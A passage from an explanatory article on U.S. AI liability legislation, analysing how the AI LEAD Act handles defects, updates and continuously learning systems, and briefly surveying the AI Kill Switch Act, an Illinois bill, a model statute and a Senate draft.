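The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, concentrates instead on lawsuits. It would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, states and the federal government sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises or dangerous defects. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the bill doesn't prescribe steps for developing a system, so juries would still have to decide how much testing was enough.

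Several of its definitions would help someone injured by a system that learns. A product's design includes its testing and fine-tuning as well as "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A developer could use substantial modification as a defence to strict liability only if a deployer (a person or company that uses or operates the system) deliberately changed the system in a way the developer hadn't authorised or reasonably anticipated. Using the system as the developer intended isn't a modification, so the insulin app's maker couldn't blame the patient whose readings led the app to learn a bad estimate.

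However, the bill would keep the time-of-sale rule. The claimant would have to prove that the defect existed "at the time of sale or distribution" and, for most design claims, that a reasonable alternative was available then. The bill doesn't define an update as a new distribution, so it leaves the most important question about changing products where American courts have left it. In claims about warnings, it judges the developer's knowledge of a risk as of the moment the product left the developer's control. A chatbot on the developer's own servers never leaves that control, so a court would have to choose another date. The bill contains no duty to warn or repair after sale, although states could keep their own stronger protections. Adding a sentence that treats each update as a new distribution would solve much of this, but it wouldn't cover continuous learning.

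The bill would have a larger effect on disputes between businesses. It counts financial loss as harm and makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit a developer's liability. Its definition of AI is broad enough that CrowdStrike's security program might qualify. A customer in Delta's position could then avoid both the economic loss rule and a cap on damages.

Other proposals deal with pieces of the problem:

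- The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest developers to be able to shut their systems down, report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Shutting down is a crude form of rollback. It would stop a dangerous agent but leave the insulin app's patients without advice.
- The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a state bill, would make a deployer liable as a developer if it made a "material and substantial change" to a system.
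- A model statute by Dean Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the resulting version. Unlike the EU's one-third threshold, this would cover a small fine-tune with wide effects, but also thousands of harmless ones.
- A Senate draft from September would combine a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws. If that included state negligence law, the wording of the federal duty would decide whether an injured person could complain about an update at all.

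None of the federal proposals is law. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* listed the bill as still in committee in June 2026, nine months after its introduction. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will have to be reintroduced.
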